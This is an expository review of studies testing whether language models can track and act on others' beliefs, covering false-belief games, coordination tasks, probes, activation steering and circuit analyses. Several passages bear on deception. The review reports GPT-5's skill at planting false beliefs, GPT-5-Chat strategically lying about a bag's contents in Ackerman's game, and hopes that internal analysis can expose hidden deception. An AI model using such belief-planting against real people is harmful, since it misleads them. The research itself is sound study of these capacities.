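| Step | Laptop | Olivia | Where Olivia thinks the laptop is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room | break room | break room | break room |
| Send Olivia to the cafeteria | break room | cafeteria | break room |
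| Move the laptop to reception | reception | cafeteria | break room |

Olivia must leave before the laptop is moved, or she will see it go. If the player later sends her through reception for another goal, she will see the laptop there and lose her false belief.

Some goals involve second-order beliefs. Suppose the goal is for Liam to think, wrongly, that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room. The player can let both of them see it there, send Liam away, and then move Olivia and the laptop to reception. Olivia then knows the laptop is in reception, but Liam still thinks she believes it is in the break room.

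Slater and colleagues wrote 24 basic goals and combined them in twos and threes to make a total of 120. They used each goal in five settings: a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. This gave 600 tasks, and in 440 of them someone must end up with a false belief. Every task also has a question version, in which the model reads a story in which the same goal is reached and must correctly answer a question about each belief and fact in it.

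Forty people recruited online did 15 tasks each, covering every task once. They first had to pass two practice tasks that involved creating a simple false belief, with up to five attempts at each. They did the tasks by dragging people and objects around a picture, because people in a pilot study had done unexpectedly badly with a text version like the one the models used. The results therefore compare models working in text with people who had passed the practice tasks and used a better interface.

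The table shows how many of the 440 false-belief tasks each passed. The figure for people is calculated from the differences between average scores that Slater and colleagues report.

| | Passed by acting | Passed by answering | Passed only by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 350 (80%) | 338 (77%) | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 209 (48%) | 355 (81%) | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 160 (36%) | 356 (81%) | 26 |
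| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 148 (34%) | 370 (84%) | 16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 (0%) | 44 (10%) | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 (0%) | 32 (7%) | 0 |
| People | about 241 (55%) | not tested | not tested |

Only GPT-5 did better than the people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse, but the difference could be chance. Someone choosing among the four stronger models by their answers to questions would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, the worst of the four at acting, and rejected GPT-5, by far the best. Riemer and colleagues warn about this problem.

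GPT-5's results also varied more with the setting than people's did. Its success rate on false-belief tasks had a standard deviation of about four percentage points across the five settings, compared with about two for people. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may depend more on associations between words. This is weak evidence in GPT-5's case, because each setting has only 88 false-belief tasks. If a player's true success rate is 80% everywhere, chance alone will produce a standard deviation of about

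√(0.8 × 0.2 / 88) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. Across all the models together, though, the hotel was significantly easier than the government building and the wedding reception significantly harder, so the setting does seem to have some effect.

The 160 tasks without false beliefs gave very different results. People passed about 89% of them, GPT-5 about 88%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 64%. Claude 3 Haiku also passed about 88%, but it passed only one of the 440 false-belief tasks. Slater and colleagues argue that true-belief goals also require theory of mind, because the player must make sure the characters see the relevant events. Haiku's score counts against this, and a player can achieve many of these goals just by putting everything where the list says while everyone is watching.

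They also describe the models' greater success with true beliefs as a good sign for safety, since deceiving someone usually means giving them a false belief. The result is less reassuring for GPT-5, whose success rate fell only from about 88% to 80% when the goal included a false belief.

### The 74 tasks that GPT-5 passed only by acting

If acting on beliefs required everything that answering questions about them does and more, a model would rarely pass a task by acting after failing its questions. GPT-5 did so 74 times. It failed the questions for 102 tasks and passed 350 of the 440 tasks by acting, so if the two results were unrelated we would expect about

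102 × 350/440 ≈ 81

such cases. The actual number is only slightly lower. GPT-5 failed 27% of the acting tasks whose questions it had also failed, compared with 20% of all acting tasks, so knowing how it did on the questions hardly helps to predict whether it will manage the task. The questions were a better guide to Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which the corresponding figures are 69% and 53%.

Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 is different. They suggest that models may find tasks easier when they can act, because companies increasingly train them as agents. The test's design may also explain the difference. A model that acts can choose a plan that is easy to keep track of, such as shutting a character in a room alone, while a model that answers questions has to follow a story somebody else planned. The researchers also allowed up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning at each step, so the model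 had several chances to think in a task with several steps. The question version has five questions for a typical pair of goals, and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong.

Some of the 74 cases may also be due to luck, since GPT-5 tried each version only once and its answers can change between attempts. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5 can produce beliefs it does not understand, but they show that failing questions is weak evidence that a model will fail when it has to act.

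### How much understanding the task requires

A short conventional program could pass all of these tasks. It would record what each character last saw and try sequences of moves until the record matched the goal. With 15 possible moves at each point and a goal that takes five, it would have to check at most

15⁵ = 759,375

sequences, which a computer can do quickly.

This program has a small causal model in Ho and colleagues' sense. It represents how seeing something produces a belief, so it can work out what Olivia would believe if she had stayed in the room. It doesn't represent desires, or how beliefs and desires lead to actions, because the characters go wherever the player sends them. Grace needs to model these as well to foresee that her T-shirt lie will move Harold but not Luke.

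The instructions for the human players also stated the rule that people form beliefs only from what they observe directly and make no assumptions. So the difficult part is the planning. GPT-5 must have done some planning, since a fixed routine could not achieve so many different combinations of goals. Its success is good evidence that it can plan using the rule that people believe what they last saw, and weaker evidence that it understands minds more generally. Slater and colleagues say that their results do not rule out shortcuts or show how similar the models' methods are to people's.

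Training on similar problems can also raise scores without much visible reasoning. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) describes training small models on theory of mind questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Models with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) learned to write clear accounts of what each character believed. Those with three billion or fewer also became accurate, but their written reasoning shrank until it meant little. They may still have tracked beliefs without writing them down, but their scores don't show whether they did.

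### A game in which talking costs points

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) designed a game that models were unlikely to have seen in training. The model is player A, its teammate is B, and its opponents are C and D. A short text describes people entering and leaving a room and putting objects into a bag, a box and a basket. Nobody can see inside the containers, but everyone in the room sees what goes into them. The text ends by naming one player, who will have to say what is in one of the containers. A correct answer earns that player's team a point.

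Before the answer, A can ask any player what is in a container, tell any player what is in one, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, and passing does not change the score. Players are allowed to lie.

Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves the room. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag, and B has to say what is in the bag. A should tell B about the ball, because doing so loses half a point but gains a whole one. If nobody had touched the apple, B would have answered correctly anyway, and telling B would only lose half a point.

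The game has four kinds of task, and a model that always makes the same move will be right half the time in each.

| Task | Speak when | Pass when |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | A has left the room while others stayed, so A should ask B | A has been there throughout |
| Teammate's knowledge | B has left and missed a change, so A should tell B | B has been there throughout |
| True or false belief | B has left and is now wrong, so A should tell B | B has left but is still right |
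| Teammate or opponent | A or B must answer and needs information that the other has | an opponent has the information or must answer (a lie also counts as correct if A knows the contents) |

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, giving each 26 kinds of scenario ten times with different objects and containers. Ten people from Slack channels about AI alignment saw each kind once. They did about equally well on all four tasks. Ackerman suspects they were brighter and more attentive than average, and uses their results only to show that the tasks are clear and that people can do them.

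The models did much worse when they had to give their move without first writing out their reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct moves for five of the models.

| Model | Own knowledge | Teammate's knowledge | True or false belief | Teammate or opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.0 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 91.7 | 56.7 | 48.0 |
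| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 90.0 | 63.3 | 77.0 |

GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 90% on the task about the teammate's knowledge, which doesn't quite fit Ackerman's conclusion that models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task without reasoning. Ackerman also concludes that newer models matched people at judging what others know, but the scores don't quite fit that either. A model could get full marks on the knowledge task with the rule "tell B if B has left the room", since B is always in the room when the right move is to pass. The same rule scores 50% on the task about true and false beliefs, where B has always left. Only GPT-5.2-chat did well on both tasks. The other four models scored between 57% and 63% on the belief task, so they may have responded more to whether B had left than to what B believed.

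#### Saying what B believes and acting on it

In another experiment, Ackerman gave six models the same scenarios but asked them what B believed was in the container. When B's belief was false, they answered correctly 99.7% of the time. They were also right 95% of the time about whether B knew the contents for certain. So the models could name B's false belief but often made the wrong move when deciding whether to tell B.

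Ackerman also replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, leaving the rules and payoffs unchanged. This raised the average score of seven models for true and false beliefs from 64% to 97%, so these models could understand the rules and choose the right move once they had the list. The reminder in SimpleToM helped models in a similar way. Seven weaker models gained little on average from the list, so they have trouble choosing the right move even when told what each player knows or believes.

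Models became less accurate when more changes to what a player knew or believed were added, but adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect when the models answered without reasoning. This supports the idea that successful models follow the characters' beliefs, and that errors come not only from confusion over long stories.

#### Does the model know that it might not know?

Without reasoning, no model did much better than chance on scenarios that tested its own knowledge. Many scored exactly 50%, which is what a model gets if it always chooses to pass. In a typical scenario, C puts an apple in the box, A leaves while the others stay, and A must say what is in the box. Ackerman counts asking B as the only correct move, because somebody may have changed the contents.

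But passing can be the better choice. If A asks and B answers truthfully, the team gains a point for the correct answer and loses half a point for the question. If A passes and says "apple", the team's expected gain is the probability that the apple is still there. A player who considers this 70% likely should expect 0.7 points from passing and 0.5 from asking. Asking has the higher expected score only if a change is more likely than not. In one of the published examples, DeepSeek R1 made much the same comparison before choosing to pass, and the test marked it wrong.

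Other evidence suggests that the models have a real difficulty here, at least when they can't reason first. When Ackerman asked six of them whether they knew for certain what was in the container, with no points at stake, they were right only 61.5% of the time. Once the list of knowledge and beliefs included a reminder that things can happen while they are out of the room, six out of seven models made the right move every time under the same payoffs, so they had probably not considered that possibility before. The payoffs may explain why a model that considers it still passes, but not why a model wrongly says it is certain.

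Models did much better when they could write out their reasoning. Even the older ones then judged others' knowledge well, and several recent ones also judged their own knowledge as well as people did. Models that called themselves "I" tended to do better than those that wrote "you", unless they used "I" very often, usually because they kept repeating that they knew the answer.

Reasoning also led to more lying. In one game, C had seen an apple go into the bag and had to say what was in it. GPT-5-Chat first worked out that C would answer "apple" and win a point, then told C that the bag contained a brick. This looks like planning with theory of mind, but Ackerman acknowledges that GPT-5-Chat might have been imitating a familiar kind of trick. The newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the study lied less than their predecessors, perhaps because of how developers had trained the models' character.

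### Choosing the same word without talking

A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without communicating, because each expects the others to find it obvious. For example, two friends who have lost each other in a station may both go to the clock. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test whether a model takes account of what its partner knows.

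Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order. They win if they choose the same word. In one game the professions are tailor and surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The researchers vary who knows what in three ways, and always tell both players which one applies.

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
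|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It fits both |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can't aim at tailoring, and knows that the tailor can aim at surgery |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Rocca and colleagues combined ten sets of words with these three conditions and three prompts. One prompt asked for the word alone, another asked the model to think step by step, and the third asked it to think about what the other player knew and would do. Each of the 14 models played 90 games, one for each combination, and no people took part. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, a smaller Gemini model, and open-weight models with 1 to 31 billion parameters.

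Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, it had difficulty, like the other models, unless it was prompted to think about the other player. The other models mostly matched on the expected word in about 20–30% of games when only one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, most of them matched on it in 10–30% of games with the most helpful prompt and almost never with the other prompts. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16, or about 6%, so many of these scores are better than chance but still low.

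In the one-sided condition, the player who knew the other's profession caused most of the failures. The surgeon can succeed by choosing a surgical word without considering the tailor, but the tailor has to recognize that the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric. The tailor often chose "fabric" or "stitches" instead. When neither player knew the other's profession, most failures happened because a player chose the word that fit its own.

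Rocca and colleagues also had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the reasoning that models wrote before choosing. In failed games, this reasoning often contained mistakes about what the partner knew, but in many other failed games the model described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose the wrong word. Asking weaker models to think about the other player often produced reasoning that contradicted the prompt.

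The researchers' idea of the right word is open to question. The players' stated goal is only to match, and they would win all 90 games if both always chose the odd word out, but the researchers would count only 30 of those wins as successes and treat the other 60 as accidents. A clever player who doesn't know the partner's profession might also notice the surgical and tailoring words, guess that each set belongs to one of the players, and choose "stitches". People might do the same, which is one reason to test them before calling that choice a mistake.

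The test may also favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the word sets as well as classifying the reasoning. Some sets depend on puns that the model is likely to recognize because it wrote them. "School", for example, links a marine biologist with a maths teacher, and "server" links a chef with a software engineer. This advantage can't explain why the model adapted so well when only one player knew the other's profession, since it had to choose a different word from the same set.

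### Sharing a house

In the tests so far, a model makes one move or directs people who obey. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) put two to four copies of a model in a simulated house and gave them chores to complete together. Each copy knows things the others don't, can't enter certain rooms, and can send only a few messages, in some cases just one. A task counts as solved when every object is in the right place and state. Afterwards the researchers ask each copy what another one knows or believes.

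The real test includes only tasks that models could complete when every copy had all the information. A failure is therefore more likely to come from how the copies share what they know than from trouble moving around the house.

The 300 tasks are divided into a standard set and a hard set. The table shows the average success rate for four of the seven models. The published percentages and margins of error correspond to 40 tasks from each set, with three attempts at each task.

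| Model | Standard, acting | Standard, answering | Hard, acting | Hard, answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasize that no model solved any hard task on all three attempts, while the seven models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the first figure requires three successes in a row and the second is an average over single attempts. A model that succeeds on 6.7% of its attempts, if they are independent, will succeed three times in a row on about one task in 3,300. It is fairer to compare 45% for answering with about 5% for acting, which is still a large gap.

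But the way the researchers produced the hard tasks helped to create this gap. A program wrote new tasks using old ones as examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that current models had failed to complete. This procedure is meant to produce low scores for acting, but it did not select for difficult questions. On the standard set, where 80% of the examples were failed tasks, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering questions, as GPT-5 did in Slater and colleagues' test.

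The recorded failures are more informative than the totals. In one task, a copy knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43 but spent 15 turns on its own chores without telling anyone. Meanwhile, a second copy guessed cabinet 40 and sent a third to put the frame there. By the time the first copy shared what it knew, its partners had used up their messages and the task was nearly over. In another task, one copy twice asked a partner to put a bowl in a kitchen that the partner couldn't enter. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems of this kind. They did not compare the models with people, who also forget to pass on information when they are busy.

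### Where the designs agree

Slater, Ackerman, Rocca and their respective colleagues used very different tasks, and no model took all three tests. All three groups found that small and older models mostly fail when they have to act on what others know, even if they can answer questions about it, and that some recent models succeed. GPT-5 did well at producing beliefs in others and, when it could reason first, at judging what its teammate knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well at choosing a word that suited its partner's knowledge.

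Written reasoning also seems to be part of the explanation, though it isn't enough by itself. The models Ackerman tested did much better with it, and GPT-5 could reason at every step of Slater and colleagues' tasks. In Rocca and colleagues' game, asking for reasoning produced more of the expected matches only in the most capable models. In weaker models, it mostly undid matches they had reached by luck.

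In both Ackerman's and Rocca's results, models also failed to allow for missing information. Models that could say what B believed did not consider that they themselves might have missed something, and models that could find a word to fit two known professions chose a word from their own profession when their partner could not have known it. NCP-ExploreToM is less likely to reveal this problem because its goals state who should be mistaken and about what.

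None of the three tests requires a model to find out what anyone wants. The characters in Slater and colleagues' test obey whatever they are told, the rules of Ackerman's test specify which players are on the same team, and both players in the word game are trying to match. A model could do well on all three and still start arguing before asking what the other person cares about, as o3 did in MindGames.

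## What is found inside language models that track beliefs

Scores on stories and games do not show how a model reached its answers, so some researchers examine the network while it processes a story. They look for signs of a character's belief in the network's internal activity and test whether changing that activity changes the answer. Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models, because companies do not give them access to the internal activity of systems such as GPT-5 and o3.

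### Activity, probes and interventions

A language model consists of many layers. It represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to that list:

new list = old list + what attention adds + what other processing adds

These lists are the model's internal activity. They change with every text, unlike the parameters, which training fixes.

Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, through many small units called attention heads. At each token, a head compares a "query" from that token with a "key" from each earlier one, and copies most from the tokens that match best. Suppose the query matches "coffee" with a score of 6 and "beer" with a score of 1. If these are the only two candidates, the share that comes from "coffee" is

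e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹) ≈ 0.993

Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, on this activity. If a head's activity were just two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, the probe would calculate

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)))

and training would choose *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* to fit stories with known answers. With weights of 2 and −1 and *b* at −1, activity of (1.5, 0.5) gives a probability of about 0.82. If the probe also does well on new stories, the activity contains the information in a form that is easy to extract.

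But the model may not use the information a probe detects, because the probe is a separate program. To find out, researchers change the model's internal activity while it runs and see whether its answer changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends such interventions because the tokens an attention head attends to are not a reliable guide to what determines the output. Interventions can also mislead. Networks have so much spare capacity that researchers can remove most heads without a drastic loss, so a head may normally contribute to the output even if removing it changes nothing.

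### Reading Noor's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for beliefs in Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher and trained probes to detect whether it was true and whether Noor would believe it.

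| Version | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

Separate probes were trained on each of Mistral's 1,024 attention heads. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true, the best with 97.8% accuracy. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, and the best reached 78.3%. Another set of probes predicted both at once, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the best reached 79.0%.

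The results for Noor's belief are less impressive than they seem. If a head recorded whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap, but didn't combine the two, a probe that adds up weighted evidence could still get three of the four rows right. That is 75%, the threshold Zhu and colleagues used in their statistical tests, and the best head scored only slightly higher. But it did about equally well on both versions of the stories, whereas a rule that gets exactly three rows right would fail half the time on one version. The head therefore probably holds more than the two separate facts.

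The joint probes are weaker evidence because the same two facts are enough to tell all four rows apart. A joint probe could therefore score 100% even if no head represents what Noor believes. Its success shows that the information needed to infer her belief is present.

### Shifting the activity

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. While Mistral answered questions about what characters believed, they pushed the activity of 16 heads in a direction taken from the probes:

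new activity = old activity + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction, σ is how much the activity normally varies along it, and α sets the strength of the push. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column counts only stories where the model was right about both versions.

| Direction of the push | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
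| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| "The character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "this is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| "The character believes this, and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The third row shows why a probe is not enough. The character's belief could be read from the model's activity, but pushing the activity along the direction the probe found did not improve the answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the stronger signal about what is true overpowered the belief signal.

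The push in the last row doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs. It also raised accuracy on false beliefs in a different set of stories, from 63.8% to 71.0%. The same kind of push left the model's score on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge exam, almost unchanged (57.5% before, 57.7% after). So the direction is not tied to the wording of one test, and the push does not disturb the model's answers in general.

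Whether the push gave Mistral a better grasp of what characters believe is less clear. Without it, the model usually answered with the true state of affairs. If this tendency was already slightly weaker when the character missed the change, a constant push away from the truth could correct many answers about false beliefs while making few of the others wrong. The push would then have removed a bias without adding understanding. In DeepSeek 7B, another small model, the push raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true beliefs from 73% to 63%. The share of stories with both answers right rose only from 37% to 38%.

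The probes' results may also depend on the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which representations of the true state stayed fairly stable when the prompt changed, while representations of other people's beliefs shifted even with changes that should not matter. GPT-3.5's answers about Sam's popcorn also changed when Ullman typed an extra space.

### One story, step by step

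Probes and pushes show where information is and whether it matters, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct those steps in Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. They chose these models because each answered more than 80% of the study's questions correctly, while smaller models often failed.

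In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes each container holds, the model should answer "coffee" for the cup and "unknown" for the bottle, because she didn't see Bob fill it. The prompt includes instructions to track each character's beliefs and the rule that a character forms a belief only by doing something or watching it happen.

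The process resembles a cloakroom, where the attendant puts a number on your coat and gives you a ticket with the same number, which is enough to find the coat later. In the model, the numbers label the order in which things appear, so Bob is the first character and Carla the second. Llama 3 70B answers the question about Carla's cup in the following steps.

1. In layers 20–34, the tokens for the characters and containers carry their labels. Bob and the bottle are "first", and Carla and the cup are "second".
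2. In layers 33–38, the drinks hold copies of these labels. "Coffee" holds "second character" and "second container", together with a label of its own, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so by layer 34 copies of "second character" and "second container" have reached the last token of the prompt.
4. Attention matches these copies with the ones at "coffee" and brings back the label "second drink", which the last token holds in layers 34–52.
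5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses "second drink" to find the token "coffee", and brings back the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. Step 4 is the binding lookback, which relies on the link between character, container and drink, and step 5 is the answer lookback.

To test this account, the researchers ran the model on pairs of stories and copied its activity at the last token from the second story's run into the original story's run. Suppose that in the second story Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and Bob then fills his bottle with water. The question is the same, so the right answer is now "tea", the first drink. When the researchers copied the activity after layer 56, the model switched to the second story's answer (here, from "coffee" to "tea") in all 80 pairs. The account predicted this, because by then the activity contained the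 word itself.

Copying the activity from layers 34–52 made the model consistently answer "beer". This is wrong for both stories, but the account predicts it, because the activity at that stage contains only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. Damage to the network could have produced many different wrong answers, but would be unlikely to produce this one so reliably.

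They tested the earlier steps in a similar way. For step 2, they reversed the order of the story's two sentences and replaced the original activity at "beer" and "coffee" with the activity at the same words in the reversed version. This changed the labels but not the words, yet the answer switched to "beer", most reliably in layers 33–38. For step 1, they exchanged the labels at the characters and containers. As predicted, the answer stayed the same when the drinks also got new labels, because the labels still matched, and changed to "beer" when the drinks kept their old ones.

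This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because each swap changed the answer in a specific way that the researchers had predicted. But each experiment used 80 cases that the model had already answered correctly, so the account explains only how these models succeed.

### When Bob can watch Carla

In other versions of the story, Bob can observe Carla's actions, but she can't observe his. Bob now knows the cup contains coffee, so the answer to a question about his belief changes from "unknown" to "coffee".

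Prakash and colleagues found a third lookback here. The model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own label, which it uses at later tokens to retrieve information from that sentence. To test this, the researchers copied the model's internal activity from a story where one character can see the other into a story where she can't, then checked whether its answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink.

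Copying the activity of the visibility sentence alone worked in layers 10–23, and copying the activity of the question and answer alone worked after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither worked by itself, but copying both did. This is what we would expect if the two places hold matching copies of a label, because replacing only one would leave them mismatched.

The researchers are less sure what this lookback retrieves. When they stopped the model from using earlier sentences while processing the visibility sentence, the swaps worked less well. This fits their guess that the lookback retrieves Carla's label, which the model could then use to find her drink, but they call the idea speculative.

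In the stories about Bob and Carla, each character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it, so the model never has to distinguish a false belief from the truth. The researchers report that the mechanism also operates in BigToM, the set of stories that includes Noor's and does contain false beliefs.

### Altering a few parameters

Another approach is to damage the network and see which abilities get worse. In the April 2025 preprint *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues altered a tiny share of a model's parameters. According to the Stevens Institute of Technology, a journal published the study in August 2025 as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. The figures below come from the preprint.

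To choose the parameters, Wu and colleagues estimated how much each one affects the model's errors on false-belief stories and their true-belief variants:

sensitivity = average of (change in error per unit change in the parameter)²

They selected the most sensitive parameters, left out those that also matter for ordinary text, and replaced each remaining one with the average of the unselected values in its part of the network. They report clear effects from altering as little as 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

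They then tested the models on Kosinski's stories, scoring each answer separately. The table averages their results for the two kinds of false-belief story and the six kinds of true-belief story. "Instruct" marks versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | False belief, before | False belief, after | True belief, before | True belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
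| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.5% | 35.0% | 62.3% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.8% | 18.8% | 72.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 77.8% | 80.0% | 55.2% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 14.5% | 33.8% | 46.2% | 39.6% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 67.3% | 67.8% | 60.0% | 62.0% |

The first three models lost much of their ability to answer questions about false beliefs. But Llama 3 8B Instruct did slightly better on these questions and worse on questions about true beliefs, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct more than doubled its low score on false beliefs. The altered parameters therefore do not play the same role in tracking false beliefs across models.

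The method also exaggerates the drops in score. For each model, Wu and colleagues tried about 25 settings for the share of parameters to alter and reported the one that lowered the overall score most. If chance typically moved each score by 2 points, independently of the others, the lowest of 25 would be about 4 points too low. That is too small to explain the largest drops, and altering parameters at random had no such effect.

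The researchers trace the damage to how most of these models encode word order. These models rotate each token's queries and keys by an angle that depends on its position, so how well two tokens match depends partly on how far apart they are. The altered parameters mostly affect the parts of the queries and keys where this encoding is strongest. Jamba doesn't encode positions this way, and its scores did not fall.

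The altered models scored lower on the stories, but they also made more mistakes when repeating a passage of text, and most did worse on MMLU. So the parameters seem to help a model locate words in any text. Blurring the print would also lower a person's score on a written false-belief test. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says that models use patterns for tracking positions to form internal "beliefs". The results support this only in that a model has to find the right words in a story before it can answer questions about anyone's beliefs.

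### Other models, desires and conversation

*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that investigates how other models work, reports "belief heads" in Pythia, a family of small open models. Disabling these heads impaired the models' ability to reason about beliefs. In a version with a billion parameters, the effect of disabling them grew along with that ability during training. The system also found belief heads in OLMo, another open family, so they are not unique to one developer's models.

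Larger models do not necessarily track beliefs better. The most accurate of the 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested was a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, less than half the size of the largest. Wu and colleagues altered the parameters of two small models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which lowered one model's average score from 55.0% to 48.8% and the other's from 50.4% to 42.6%.

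Reasoning models are harder to examine with swaps like those in the story about Bob and Carla. A reasoning model might write "Carla did not see Bob fill the bottle" in its reasoning and then base its answer on that sentence. Researchers would then have to change the text as well as the model's internal activity to find out what the answer depends on.

Most of these experiments look for representations of beliefs, not desires. Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing desires by asking what a character would do next. Pushing Mistral's activity raised its accuracy on this question from 30% to 41% for characters with false beliefs, a much smaller gain than on questions about what the characters believed. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models' theory of mind works together with their pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out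 what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Speakers' intentions depend on their desires as well as their beliefs, so pragmatic reasoning is a natural place to look for representations of desires.

It is also uncertain whether mechanisms found in short stories operate in conversation. Bob and Carla each handle one container, so the labels "first" and "second" are enough to distinguish the characters and the containers. In a long conversation, someone may change her mind several times about the same thing, and order of appearance won't distinguish her old belief from her new one. Users also don't normally say what they have and haven't seen. Prakash and colleagues hope that studying internal activity will eventually help detect deception and persuasion that can't be seen in a model's output. The method would then have to work when nobody has instructed the model to track beliefs or told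 it how people form them.

### Bookkeeping, photographs and minds

The steps that Prakash and colleagues found would also let a model answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which isn't a question about beliefs. Earlier research had shown that models use similar labels to track objects and their properties in texts unrelated to beliefs. Only the visibility lookback deals with what one person can learn about another's actions.

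In an undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) tested more directly whether a model has mechanisms specifically for reasoning about minds. Sahin used Qwen2.5 14B, one of the models that Prakash and colleagues studied, and compared stories about outdated beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. If someone photographs a marble in a basket and then moves it to a box, the photograph still shows it in the basket, and a model can work that out without tracking anyone's beliefs.

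Sahin found a group of attention heads in the middle layers that detect when an earlier representation no longer matches the world. The same heads affected the answer whether the representation was a belief or a photograph. A separate group in later layers retrieved the word for the answer. Sahin concludes that the model may use a general method for detecting when a representation is out of date, and that it does not rely on memorized stories or have special machinery for minds.

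A general mechanism could still be part of theory of mind. Beliefs and photographs both represent the world and can be wrong, and three-year-olds have trouble with both. Experiments on a language model alone can't show whether such a mechanism meets the stricter of Hu and colleagues' two standards, because that depends on how people reason about beliefs.

Ho and colleagues think theory of mind requires a causal model. If they are right, the lookbacks provide a small part of one, which is the link from seeing to believing. When the researchers changed what Bob could see, the model's answer about his belief changed correctly. But the prompt stated this link explicitly, so the experiment shows that the model can apply it and is weaker evidence that the model had learned it on its own.

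Comparing beliefs with photographs could extend this work, because new information can change a belief but not a photograph. If Bob phones Carla to say that he has emptied the bottle, she will probably believe him, while a photograph of the full bottle will still show it full. If she wants beer, her belief will also affect where she looks for it. Researchers could use such stories to test whether the heads Sahin found are enough to explain a model's answers, or whether other parts of the network become important when a belief changes or leads to an action.
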